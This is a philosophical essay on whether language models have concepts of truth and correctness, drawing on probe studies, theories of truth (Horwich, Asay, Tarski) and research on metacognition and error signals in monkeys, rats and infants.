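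Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks combine ideas systematically. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that such networks could not explain why thought is systematic unless they were a way of implementing symbols. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a small network trained on many invented languages could combine words about as systematically as people do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) retested this network and found that it failed by Lake and Baroni's own standards, both on their main invented language and on languages with slightly different rules. Small changes to the training data also produced networks that were plainly unsystematic. These results concern one specialised network, so they are weak evidence about large language models. But they show that a network can look systematic on one set of tests and fail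 on a slightly different set.

### Features as analogues of concepts

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that some directions in a model's activations, which researchers call features, are functional analogues of human concepts. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at Anthropic found it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each activation down into a few active features out of a very large set. Beckmann and Queloz take this feature through four tests, and the same tests can be applied to the correctness signal:

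| Test | Golden Gate Bridge feature | Correctness signal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: does it respond to its object in many forms? | Yes, to descriptions in several languages and to pictures | Partly: one direction learned from sums works for cities, but others carry over poorly |
| Specificity: does it respond most strongly only to that object? | Yes | Doubtful, because recall explains much of the signal in some studies |
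| Causal role: does it affect what the model does? | Yes, very strongly | Probably, though the measured effects are small |
| Normativity: can the model apply it wrongly? | Yes, on either of two theories | Only if training gave it the right function |

The effect of the bridge feature was easy to recognise because Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, with an orange colour, towers and suspension cables. The equivalent for correctness would be a model that called wrong answers correct, including other people's. Most steering experiments measured whether the model's own answers improved, which does not test for that effect.

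Beckmann and Queloz offer two ways to pass the normativity test. On one theory, a system passes if people can judge whether it has applied the concept correctly. Language models plausibly meet this condition, because people judge what they write all the time. But nobody judges the activations, so this theory may give the model's words a standard of correctness without giving one to the feature. On the other theory, the standard comes from the function that training gave a state. This suits a correctness signal better but leaves open which function training gave the signal.

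None of the four tests concerns combination. They correspond closely to the conditions for representation. Beckmann and Queloz compare features to concepts because a feature brings together many descriptions of one thing, as a concept does. That similarity is real, but a concept also combines with other thoughts. Claude's description of itself as orange, with towers and cables, might hint at this, since those things follow from being the bridge. Association could also explain the description, because the same words often occur near the bridge's name.

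The four tests don't cover another difference between the bridge feature and a correctness signal. The bridge feature is active when the bridge comes up, whatever the text says about it. A similar feature for correctness would respond to the word "wrong", to its translations and perhaps to a teacher's red cross. A probe for correctness, however, responds to "7 + 5 = 12", which doesn't mention correctness. A person uses the same concept to understand the remark "that's wrong" and to judge that a sum is wrong. A model might have one direction for the topic of error and an unconnected one that separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither direction would then serve both purposes, as the concept does.

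Researchers could test whether the two directions are connected by telling a model that a stranger's answer to an obscure question was wrong. If they are, the correctness score should be low the next time that answer comes up, and the model should tend to look for a different one.

### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a state should meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief. They are looking for a mechanism that labels a sentence true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes.

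**Accuracy** requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy.

**Coherence** requires the tags to be consistent with one another. If a model tags "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also tag the two joined by "and" as true. It should tag "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way.

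**Uniformity** requires one method of reading the tags to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. A model that stored truth differently for each subject might still track it, but researchers could not use what they learned in one subject to read the model's beliefs about another.

**Use** requires the tags to guide the model's output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might recommend a newspaper instead.

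These standards work better together than separately. For example, truth in an imaginary world is as coherent as truth in this one, but requiring the tags to be useful to the model helps to exclude it, because beliefs about an imaginary world would rarely help anyone act successfully in this one.

A signal that met all four standards would be strong evidence that the model has something like beliefs, but much weaker evidence that it has a concept of truth. A dog may believe there is food in its bowl without being able to think that its belief is true. Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a thought from the act of accepting it. A tag seems to belong with the act because it marks a sentence as accepted, whereas a concept of truth can be part of the sentence's content.

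The difference between using the concept of truth and tagging a sentence as true is clearest when the thinker doesn't accept the sentence. Someone who is sure that Volvo makes the B58 bus can still think, "If it is true that BMW makes it, the spare parts come from Munich." She uses the concept of truth in the if-clause without tagging the clause as true. A system that can only tag sentences could reject "BMW makes it", but it would need something more to suppose that the sentence was true and work out what followed.

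Coherence is some evidence about which concepts a model has. A model can't reliably judge new conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" unless it can combine their parts, so success would be evidence that it has something like the concept of conjunction, and perhaps of France. It wouldn't be evidence that the tag itself is one of the parts that combine.

### The concept of truth

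Philosophers have studied one close relative of correctness in great detail, which is truth. Most of them accept some version of the equivalence schema:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

Putting any statement in place of p gives an instance, such as "The proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white." Paul Horwich holds that having the concept of truth consists in being disposed to accept these instances. On this view, truth has no hidden nature that a thinker must discover. The word "true" is useful because it lets people endorse claims they cannot repeat. Someone who trusts Ann may say "Everything Ann said is true" without remembering what Ann said. If they later hear what it was, the schema tells them what they are committed to:

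1. Everything Ann said is true.
2. Ann said that Volvo makes the B58 bus.
3. So the proposition that Volvo makes the B58 bus is true.
4. So Volvo makes the B58 bus.

The last step applies the schema from left to right. Without the word "true", the speaker would need an endless list of statements, beginning with "if Ann said that snow is white, then snow is white".

A chatbot will readily write and defend instances of the schema. If that counts as accepting them, the chatbot has the concept by Horwich's standard, whatever a probe finds in its activations. A stricter reading could require the model to treat "p" and "it is true that p" alike in reasoning, not just agree when asked. Even then, the correctness signal would matter only if it helped explain why the model treats them alike. So on Horwich's account, whether the model has the concept is a separate question from whether the signal is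 the concept.

Asay argues in *TRUTH* that the concept of truth is part of every thought that can be true or false. Asay's main reason is that "snow is white" and "it is true that snow is white" seem to express the same thought. If they do, that explains why each follows from the other. It also means that thinking the first requires the concept of truth, since thinking the second does. Asay compares this to the way nobody could think "snow is white and grass is green" without the concept of conjunction, even though the thought isn't about conjunction.

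Asay concludes that the concept of truth is simply the ability to have thoughts that are true or false. To support this, he imagines a community whose language has no word for "true". Its members do physics, disagree with one another and distinguish descriptions from make-believe. On Horwich's account, the concept of truth is what people express with the word "true", so he has to say that this community lacks it. Asay finds this implausible, and on this point he seems right.

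Asay also denies that people use the concept of truth to sort thoughts into true and false ones. To find out whether "Donald is a duck" is true, we look at Donald, and once we have decided that he is a duck, there is nothing left to check. If Asay is right, a probe that sorts sentences by truth is the wrong kind of test for the concept. Any model that can think would already have the concept, and having a direction that separates true sentences from false ones wouldn't give it to a model that can't.

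This makes the concept very easy to have. Asay expects that infants and perhaps many animals have it, and he rejects the suggestion that children acquire it at about four, when they begin to understand that other people can have false beliefs. He allows that they may need much longer to master it. But on this view, the schoolchild who understands errors differs in mastery from the one who only compares sums with a key, and most people in this debate want to know about mastery.

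The argument from equivalence can also be questioned. Asay recognises that two thoughts can be equivalent without being the same, as "snow is white" and "snow is white and 2 = 2" are. And if adding "it is true that" to a thought changes nothing, the reason may be that neither the original thought nor the longer one contains the concept of truth, as some philosophers hold, rather than that both do. Asay replies that truth does add something in other cases. For example, asserting a thought means presenting it as true, which is more than just presenting it. That reply shows that some thoughts need the concept, but not that all do.

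Even if Asay is right about truth, his conclusion doesn't carry over to correctness. "It is true that Volvo makes the B58 bus" is about a bus. "'Volvo' is a correct answer to 'Who makes the B58 bus?'" is about an answer and a question as well. The two are connected by a schema of their own:

"Volvo" is a correct answer to "Who makes the B58 bus?" if and only if Volvo makes the B58 bus.

A thinker could understand the right-hand side without having any idea what questions and answers are, so the two sides can't express the same thought. Asay accepts this for the similar case of calling a sentence true, which he says introduces a new subject, the sentence. Having a concept of correctness therefore requires being able to think about answers.

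### Tests for a concept of truth or correctness

The uses of "true" described above suggest an experiment. Suppose a model reads Ann's claim that BMW makes the B58 bus, and the correctness score for the claim is low. Researchers raise that score and change nothing else. If the signal plays the part of a concept, the change should affect other judgements in different ways:

| Use of "true" | What the model reads next | What raising the score should do |
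|---|---|---|
| Negation | "It is not true that BMW makes the bus." | Make the model reject this |
| Conditional | "If Ann's claim is true, the parts come from Munich." | Make the model conclude that the parts come from Munich |
| Generalisation | "Everything Ann said is true." | Make the model more willing to accept this |
| Another speaker | "Ben says that Volvo makes the bus, not BMW." | Make the model say that Ben is wrong |

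The pattern of results matters more than any single one. A direction that only made the model agreeable would make it accept the negation and agree with Ben, while one that only made it confident would strengthen whatever it was already going to say. Only a signal that the model uses as information about Ann's claim should push some of these judgements one way and some the other. The model's judgement of the conditional should stay the same, because whether the parts would come from Munich if BMW made the bus doesn't depend on whether BMW makes it.

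Existing experiments cover mainly the first row, and only partly. Some middle-layer probes rank negated sentences correctly, which shows how the signal responds to negation but not what the model infers from the signal. Good performance on the four tasks without any intervention would also be weak evidence, because a model might reach the right verdicts without using the signal.

A positive result would nearly meet Peacocke's requirement, since the signal would be helping to drive inferences with the right form. It would satisfy Evans only if it also held for maps, proofs and the model's own earlier answers. For Fodor, it would be useful evidence about what the signal means, but no list of inferences could make the signal the concept of truth.

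### Tarski and the sentence about the probe

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no experiment could find a probe that captures truth, because such a probe is impossible. The argument adapts a theorem of Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a predicate that applies to exactly its own true sentences. Jansma considers a sentence, D, which says that the truth probe's score for D comes out as FALSE. There are two possibilities:

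1. The probe scores D as TRUE. Then D is false, because it says that the score is FALSE, so the probe is wrong.
2. The probe scores D as FALSE. Then D is true, because it says exactly that, so the probe is wrong again.

The argument works for any probe that one can describe in English, however complicated. Jansma tried it on a probe trained on 120 sentences for the model Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 94 percent of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were on sentences about arithmetic. It correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so it did not fail on every sentence that refers to itself. Its scores for sentences like D followed no clear pattern.

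Degrees of truth do not solve the problem. With scores from 0 to 1, "This sentence is not true" can consistently score 0.5, because it then has the same score as its negation (x = 1 − x gives x = 0.5). But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5." If it scores below 0.5, it is true and should score 1. If it scores 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. Jansma calls the case of D a paradox, but it is an ordinary mistake. The probe gives D a score, that score makes D either true or false, and the probe is wrong about D. It follows that no probe is right about every sentence, and nobody expected one to be. A representation has to be capable of error, so a guaranteed error on a few peculiar sentences doesn't show that a direction fails to represent truth. The argument also leaves open whether a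 probe could be right about every sentence that doesn't mention probes, including all the sentences about cities and buses.

If the argument showed that models lack a concept of truth, it would show the same about people. One example is the sentence "Ann will never judge this sentence to be true." If Ann judges it to be true, it is false, and if she never does, she has missed a truth that everyone else can see. Ann's judgements therefore can't match the truth perfectly, but nobody would conclude that she lacks a concept of truth.

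Unlike a probe, Ann can understand the sentence and explain why she is bound to get it wrong, which is a good sign that she has the concept. But the probe only measures the model, and the question is about the model, which can discuss such sentences too. Horwich's account has to allow for similar exceptions. The instance of the schema for "This proposition is not true" leads to a contradiction, so a sensible person won't accept every instance.

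Asay draws nearly the opposite lesson from Tarski. Tarski showed how to define truth for a language that has no truth predicate of its own. If a language contains only two sentences, one meaning that snow is white and the other that grass is green, defining truth for it only requires stating that the first is true if and only if snow is white, and the second if and only if grass is green. Asay takes this to show that speakers can have the concept of truth without having a word for it. Jansma does not deny that truth probes are useful, and he notes that Tarski's theorem has not seriously hindered mathematics.

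### Whether a model has anything that could be true

In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha raises a more basic objection than Jansma's, that language models have no internal representation of propositions, which are the things that are true or false. Models represent tokens, and a token such as "Paris" is not true or false by itself. Without propositions, Mácha argues, truth has nothing to apply to, and this is the main reason models make things up. Mácha thinks a language model has no concept of truth, whereas a person who talks nonsense without caring whether it is true at least understands the standard they are ignoring.

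In one study, researchers edited a model to give the capital of Namibia as "Windhoek" instead of "Namibia". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha infers that models have no dedicated place to store a fact. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that the middle layers can represent propositions, but Mácha replies that those layers take shape during later training and inherit its side effects. This reply is mistaken, because pretraining adjusts the weights in every layer.

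Mácha also concedes that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a very large number of vectors. This seems to give up the main claim, because a model can have a representation that is spread out, even if it is hard to correct without disturbing others. The editing results show that the representations overlap and that current methods of editing them are clumsy.

The explanation of false answers is also incomplete, because a mistake like Gemma's answer "BMW" may come from failing to use a correct representation rather than lacking one. Mácha makes a similar point against a proof that every language model must sometimes give false answers. The proof depends on a construction like Jansma's, and Mácha objects that models also make mistakes on questions that have nothing to do with self-reference. Similarly, a general lack of propositions can't explain why a model gets one question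 about buses wrong and another right.

Mácha thinks models give false answers too often for an interpreter to treat them as rational speakers with mostly true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with an unknown language suggests that a fairer test would start with questions that are easy for the speaker. Models usually answer correctly that Paris is in France, so their mistakes about obscure birthdays are no more surprising than a traveller's mistakes about monetary policy.

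Mácha's remedy would give each simple proposition its own vector, independent of all the others. But a space of 2,560 dimensions can hold at most 2,560 linearly independent vectors, far too few for the facts a model stores. The remedy would also make it harder to explain how thoughts combine. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" had unrelated vectors, nothing about the vectors would explain why anyone who can think one can think the other. Evans's constraint requires thoughts to share parts, which makes some overlap between propositions unavoidable.

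Mácha's objection still raises a serious question about whether a model combines ideas into a thought or only activates them together. A model might activate features for Oslo, Rome and north without representing which city is further north. One way to check is to use pairs of true and false sentences made of the same words, such as "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Oslo". If a probe could tell which sentence was true in many such pairs, including pairs of cities absent from its training data, it would have to be detecting something that depends on how the words fit together. It would also need to work on sentences phrased with "south", because otherwise it could succeed by checking whether the more northerly city comes first.

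## Signals of error in humans and animals

A rat or a one-year-old baby probably can't think "if the sum is wrong, so is the total", but both seem to respond to their own mistakes before anyone corrects them. This makes them good cases for asking how much a creature must understand about error to detect it. Donald Davidson argued that a creature can't believe anything unless it has the concept of a belief, and so some grasp that its beliefs could be mistaken. If he was right, the concept of error can't develop out of simpler signals that track a believer's mistakes, because every believer already has it.

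### Davidson's argument

Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. She is surprised, but she might not have been if she had no belief about what was in the pocket. Davidson thought her surprise involves noticing a contrast between what she believed and what turned out to be true, which requires a belief about a belief.

He made the argument in two essays, "Thought and Talk" and "Rational Animals". It concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it in three steps:

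1. Anything with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything with the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes. Davidson connected belief with what he called objective truth. He thought that a believer must understand that things can differ from how it takes them to be, and that people get this understanding by talking with others about a world they share. A wider theory that ties having beliefs to interpreting other people partly motivated him, but one can assess the three steps without it.

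Roskies argues that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes the whole argument work. The phrase might mean the understanding of false belief that psychologists test in children, which most studies find at about the age of four. But a two-year-old who shouts "I want the green monkey!" clearly wants something, so she has propositional attitudes before she has the concept. Some newer experiments suggest that babies understand false beliefs before they can talk, in which case the concept doesn't require language.

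The phrase might instead mean the ability to treat others as having mental states. Subordinate chimpanzees go for food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see, which suggests that they keep track of what others see, again without language. It is less clear whether any animal treats others as having beliefs in particular.

The least demanding meaning of "the concept of belief" is a grasp of the difference between appearance and reality, which is what Davidson's example of surprise seems to require. In an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-old babies watched someone put one toy behind a screen and then another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys react similarly to unexpected outcomes. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't depend on language. In her view, Davidson's argument seems convincing because readers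 take "the concept of belief" in a weak sense when he links it to having beliefs and in a strong sense when he links it to language.

Davidson could reply that a long look isn't surprise in his sense. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain such looks as the baby asking a question about the world, roughly "how did that happen?", without thinking about a belief. But this reply would remove Davidson's main support, because if babies can respond to a mismatch between the world and their expectations without thinking about those expectations, surprise is no longer evidence that believers need the concept of belief. So the argument probably fails, and a creature can have beliefs, and detect errors in them, without any concept of error.

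### Passing on a hard question

J. David Smith and colleagues began the modern study of doubt in animals with a dolphin that had to classify tones by pitch. Smith et al. (2019) recall that they scored how much the dolphin hesitated, slowed and wavered at each pitch, which made them wonder whether animals feel doubt at the same cognitive level as people do.

Later experiments let animals express doubt by declining to answer. The University at Buffalo's *New Research Finds Some Animals Know Their Cognitive Limits* (2003) describes studies that gave people, a group of rhesus monkeys and one dolphin a mix of easy and hard trials. A correct answer earned a reward, and a wrong one brought a timeout, a dull wait before the next trial. In a typical version for monkeys, the animal judges which of two lines is longer, or whether a patch of dots is dense or sparse. It can also touch a third symbol to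 skip to the next trial with no reward or timeout. Most macaques, the group that includes rhesus monkeys, use this symbol more as the judgement gets harder.

That pattern alone is weak evidence that a monkey monitors itself. The hard stimuli are on the screen, so it could learn to avoid lines of nearly equal length. Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment tested memory instead. A rhesus monkey saw a picture, waited, and later had to pick the same picture out of several. On some trials, before the test pictures appeared, it had to choose between taking the test and declining it for a less preferred food. On others it had to take the test.

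According to Crystal (2019), an animal that can tell whether it still has the memory should do better on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 trials out of 100 and otherwise guesses among four pictures. If it has to take every test, it will get 70 right, 60 from memory and 10 by luck. If it declines 40 tests at random, it will still get about 70 percent of the rest right. If it declines exactly the 40 for which it has forgotten the picture, it will get all of the other 60 right.

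*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* reports that Hampton's monkeys became less accurate as the delay grew, and that they declined more tests after long delays. When they could decline, their accuracy on the tests they took stayed high even after long delays. The choice to decline must therefore depend on something that varies with the memory itself. A monkey that had learned only that it does badly after long delays would decline more often after them, but it would be no more accurate on the tests it chose to take than on forced tests after the same delay.

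Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had rhesus monkeys judge answers they had already given. Each monkey saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, it chose between two symbols. One led to a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other led to a small reward regardless. The monkeys chose the riskier symbol more often after right answers than after wrong ones. This is closer to judging an answer than Hampton's experiment was, because the monkeys had already answered when they chose a symbol.

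Experiments on rats provide the best control for difficulty. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes work by Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen in which rats sniffed a mixture of odours and chose a side according to which odour was stronger. The reward came only after several seconds, and a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial. The rats' willingness to wait differed between right and wrong choices even when the mixture was the same, so the odours alone cannot explain the difference. The activity of about 20 percent of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice was correct. Comparing a language model's right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty in the same way.

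### Babies and the brain's response to errors

Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, adapted the rat experiment for babies. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes while each of 29 18-month-old babies watched, drew a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and then asked the baby to point to the toy. The baby could then search the chosen box, but the toy was in a pocket out of reach, so the length of the search measured how sure the baby was. The babies searched longer after pointing to the correct box, but only with the three-second delay, which was also the only delay at which they pointed correctly more often than chance.

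In a second experiment, 22 babies of the same age sometimes received a box they couldn't open. They could ask a caregiver to open it or reach for the other box. After a three-second delay, they asked for help more often when their first choice was right and switched more often when it was wrong. After a twelve-second delay, there was no such difference.

A strong memory of the toy could make a baby both more likely to point correctly and more willing to keep looking, without the baby assessing its own choice. Goupil and Kouider reply that memories fade, so on this account babies should search less after longer delays whether they are right or wrong. They found no significant effect of delay. But memory strength alone may still explain the results. Suppose some memories are strong after three seconds and nearly all have faded after twelve. Babies would then search longer after right choices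 than after wrong ones only when the delay was short, as they did. This account still predicts shorter searches on average after long delays, but an experiment with 29 babies could easily miss that difference.

The third experiment also measured brain activity. A face flashed on the left or right of a screen for 50 to 300 milliseconds, and 55 one-year-olds tended to look towards it. After a delay the face reappeared in the same place, clearly visible, so a baby that had looked the right way had reason to keep looking there. After flashes of at least 200 milliseconds, the babies kept looking longer if their first glance had been correct than if it had been wrong. With shorter flashes, their first glances were no better than chance, and they looked for equally long after correct and wrong ones.

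Goupil and Kouider were looking for the error-related negativity, a brief negative change in voltage that scalp electrodes record when an adult makes a mistake. It is largest over the front and centre of the head, begins within about a tenth of a second of the mistake, and originates in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling behaviour. Its size varies with people's confidence in their response, and it is related to the corrections they make afterwards. Many researchers think it reflects a comparison between the response a person should have made and the one they made. It occurs for errors about things people consciously saw, but not for errors about images shown too briefly to see. When people notice their mistake, a positive change in voltage follows the negative one.

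The one-year-olds had a similar negative response. It was larger after wrong glances than after correct ones, again only for the longer flashes, and peaked about 400 milliseconds after the eye movement. Slower connections in an immature brain may explain the delay. The later positive change did not appear, though further eye movements could have hidden it.

Earlier work had found a similar response in babies of six and nine months when they saw a small sum come out wrong, so the response may be a general reaction to unexpected events. But in Goupil and Kouider's experiment, nothing on the screen had yet indicated that the baby was looking the wrong way. The mismatch must have been between two things already in its brain, such as what it had seen and where it had moved its eyes. The experiment is good evidence that babies' brains register such mismatches without language, but it leaves open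 whether they represent the glance as a mistake.

### Guiding thought without thinking about it

A metarepresentation represents something as a representation. For example, someone who says that a road sign gives the wrong distance is expressing a metarepresentation, because the remark is about what the sign represents, whereas a remark that the sign is rusty is only about its metal. Philosophers who study these experiments disagree about whether animals and babies represent their own perceptions and memories in a similar way.

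Peter Carruthers thinks the experiments give little reason to say that animals think about their own mental states. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he argues that psychologists use "metacognition" both for the control of thought and for thought about thought. One process can control another without being about it, as Carruthers and Williams point out. Attention, for example, controls perception, but nobody thinks it is about perception. The thought "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is about a mental state, whereas "the left-hand line is longer" is only about a line. Carruthers and Williams see no evidence that monkeys have thoughts of the first kind.

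They explain the monkeys' choices by risk. An animal faced with two similar lines imagines choosing one, expects that this may well lead to a timeout, and finds skipping the trial more attractive. Suppose a reward is worth 1, a timeout costs 0.5 and skipping is worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − 0.5(1 − p).

A guess has an expected value of 0.25 with two options, which makes answering better than skipping, but about −0.25 with six, which makes skipping better. Capuchin monkeys fit this pattern. They made little sensible use of the skip option when there were two choices, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins are just less sensitive to risk, and in a later experiment with six choices, the monkeys did begin to skip hard trials.

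This result undermines the claim that capuchins lack an ability that macaques have. But it doesn't favour risk over metacognition as the explanation, because even a person who knows she is unsure has no reason to skip when a guess will probably earn a reward.

Carruthers and Williams explain Hampton's results in a similar way. A monkey that still remembers the picture expects to do well and takes the test, while one that has forgotten it doesn't. They argue that having or lacking a memory just is acting in one way with it and in another without it. The animal can also answer the memory test without thinking about an answer, because it can think "that one was on the screen before". They don't discuss the babies' brain response, but a first-order account of it is also possible. The brain may detect a conflict between seeing a face on the left and looking right, without classifying either as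 an error.

People who take the same tests say they skipped because they were unsure. Carruthers and Williams don't find this decisive, because people are often wrong about what caused their behaviour and readily attribute it to their thoughts. They cite a study of adults with and without autism that compared performance on an uncertainty task like the monkeys' with performance on verbal confidence ratings. The two were almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the animal-style task but worse on the ratings. One would expect these results if confidence ratings draw on the ability to understand minds in general and skipping does not.

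Joëlle Proust agrees that skipping doesn't require metarepresentation, but she counts it as metacognition. She distinguishes conceptual metacognition, in which people judge their own thoughts using beliefs about themselves, from procedural metacognition, in which feelings guide what a creature does with its thoughts. When someone tries to recall a name, how soon anything comes to mind, how long the search takes and how many alternatives come up all help predict whether they will succeed. The brain learns which of these cues have accompanied success, and the cues produce a conscious feeling of knowing or doubt that leads the person to keep trying or give up. The feeling evaluates the attempt without representing the name, or the memory, as something that could be right or wrong.

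Proust's evidence includes a test of children aged about three and a half who had learned pairs of animals and objects. Their confidence ratings did not differ between pairs they remembered and pairs they didn't. But they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence when they had answered correctly. In another study, three-year-olds skipped hard trials sensibly, and how well they did so was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs.

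Carruthers and Proust both rely on the finding that skipping and explicit judgement are separable, so that finding can't decide between them. The near-zero correlation in adults is still awkward for Proust, because she accepts that people interpret their metacognitive feelings when they make explicit judgements, so the two abilities should be at least weakly related. The rat results count against the simplest alternative to Proust's view, that animals learn a fixed value for each stimulus. They are weaker evidence against Carruthers, because a rat's estimate of risk could vary with how clearly it smelled the mixture on a given trial.

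Carruthers also objects that Proust's account makes metacognition trivial, because the brain predicts the results of the body's movements too, and nobody calls that thinking about thinking. Proust replies that metacognition serves a goal of getting information right and works through feelings that the whole creature can act on or ignore, while most movement control does neither. This distinction is a reasonable way to limit the word "metacognition". It doesn't show, and Proust doesn't claim, that the monkeys represent their answers as answers.

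But her account may help with a problem about concepts. Fodor objected to Peacocke that a thinker who accepts an inference because of its form must already recognise that form. Shea suggests in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that the sense that a conclusion follows from its premises could be a metacognitive feeling. If so, a thinker could sense that a step is right without having the concept of a valid step.

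### Prediction errors

Nicholas Shea also defends a position between those of Proust and Carruthers on the one hand and Davidson on the other, which is that some signals are metarepresentations although they involve no concepts. His example, in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), is a signal that helps animals learn what to expect. If V is the reward an animal expects and r is the reward it gets, the prediction error is

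δ = r − V

and the animal changes its expectation by a fraction α of that error:

new V = V + αδ.

A monkey that expects 4 drops of juice and gets 6 has a prediction error of 2. If the learning rate α is 0.1, it will expect 4.2 drops next time.

Computer scientists worked out this kind of learning before anyone knew that brains used it. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues then recorded dopamine neurons in the brains of monkeys that had learned that a signal such as a light came about a second before some juice:

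| What the monkey expected | What happened | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Juice | Positive | Fired more |
| Juice | Juice | Zero | Did not change |
| Juice | Nothing | Negative | Fired less |

These neurons responded to the difference between the juice the monkey received and the juice it expected. They did not fire more every time juice came, as they would have if they simply registered reward.

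Shea holds that a state is a metarepresentation if the conditions under which it is correct, or is carried out, concern the content of another representation. On his account, the dopamine signal represents how much too low or too high the expectation was, and it directs the brain to revise the expectation to match. Both parts concern what another state represents, so the signal meets his condition.

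Cases in which the monkey has a false expectation help to separate Shea's reading from the view that the signal represents only a fact about the world, such as "this is more juice than usual". Suppose the usual amount is 6 drops, the monkey expects 4, and it gets 6. The prediction error is 2, although the monkey got exactly the usual amount. If the signal meant "2 drops more than usual", it would be wrong, yet raising the expectation is the right response. The signal helps the monkey learn because it indicates how far the expectation was off. On theories that base content on how a signal contributes to success, this favours Shea's reading. Even if the signal only gives an instruction, the instruction is to change an expectation.

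This makes metarepresentation much easier to have than Davidson supposed. A few lines of computer code that store and update an expected reward would seem to meet the condition, if the stored number represents anything. But the signal has almost none of the flexibility of a concept. It can't apply to another animal's expectations or to a claim about the weather, and it can't occur in an "if" clause. Carruthers has criticised some of Shea's examples, but in later work he accepts that metarepresentation can occur without concepts. His best candidates are appraisals of mental effort, and states such as curiosity or a failed memory search, which he thinks involve representing something as unknown.

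### An answer as an answer

These disputes suggest that changing the stakes can help distinguish a signal that represents an answer as wrong from one that only makes a system more cautious. Proust describes an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens for correct answers and lost them all if they made a mistake. They could cash in their tokens before answering, and often did so when they were uncertain. Here, a state that represents risk should change with the number of tokens at stake, while a state that represents the chance of being right should stay the same. Researchers could similarly tell a language model that a wrong answer loses ten points instead of one. If its correctness signal falls for the same question and answer, the signal is at least partly about risk. If the signal stays the same but the model declines to answer more often, that supports the view that the signal tracks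 correctness.

A signal could pass this test without being about any particular answer, because some probes, such as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues', read the model before it has answered. The closest human parallel is probably the feeling of knowing that Proust describes, which tells a person whether to keep searching for a name they haven't yet recalled. The probe that marked "BMW" as a mistake read a finished answer, so it could have detected a state about that answer. The symbols in the Kornell experiment likewise came after the monkeys' answers. But Gemma still preferred "BMW", and nothing in the Gemma experiment revised the answer in response to the signal.

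Shea's account requires a link of that kind. Suppose a model has written two intermediate results, and researchers lower the correctness signal for only one of them. If the model then hedges on both, the signal has only made it more cautious. If it reworks only the result with the lowered signal, the signal functions as a representation of that result as wrong, though the model could do this without a concept of error.

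*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* applies the psychologists' term "metacognition" to language models and calls for the uncertainty a model expresses to match its internal state. By Carruthers's standard, such a match is not enough for metacognition. A nervous speaker's voice may shake in proportion to her nerves even if she hasn't noticed that she is nervous. Similarly, an uncertain state could make a model write "probably" without the model representing its answer as possibly wrong.

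## Views on which no internal state settles the question

Unlike most of the theories considered so far, two philosophical traditions do not locate concepts inside the model. On one view, concepts belong to shared practices in which people correct one another and ask for reasons. On the other, a creature has whatever beliefs and concepts make the best sense of its behaviour. If either view is right, a probe could succeed on a model that has no concept of correctness, or fail on one that does.

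### Seeming right and being right

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a diarist who writes "S" whenever he has a certain private sensation. Nobody else can tell when he has it, and he can check an entry only against his own impression that today's sensation is the same as last week's. Wittgenstein concluded that whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, so it makes no sense to talk about "right" here. He compared consulting the same memory again to buying a second copy of the morning paper to check whether the first was accurate.

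A correctness signal likewise doesn't supply a standard for judging whether it is right. It is high for some answers and low for others, and a second direction in the activations that agrees with it may be no more of an independent check than a second copy of the same newspaper. The standard has to come from outside these internal states. On teleological theories it comes from the history of training, while many of Wittgenstein's followers locate it in practices such as teaching, looking things up and settling disagreements.

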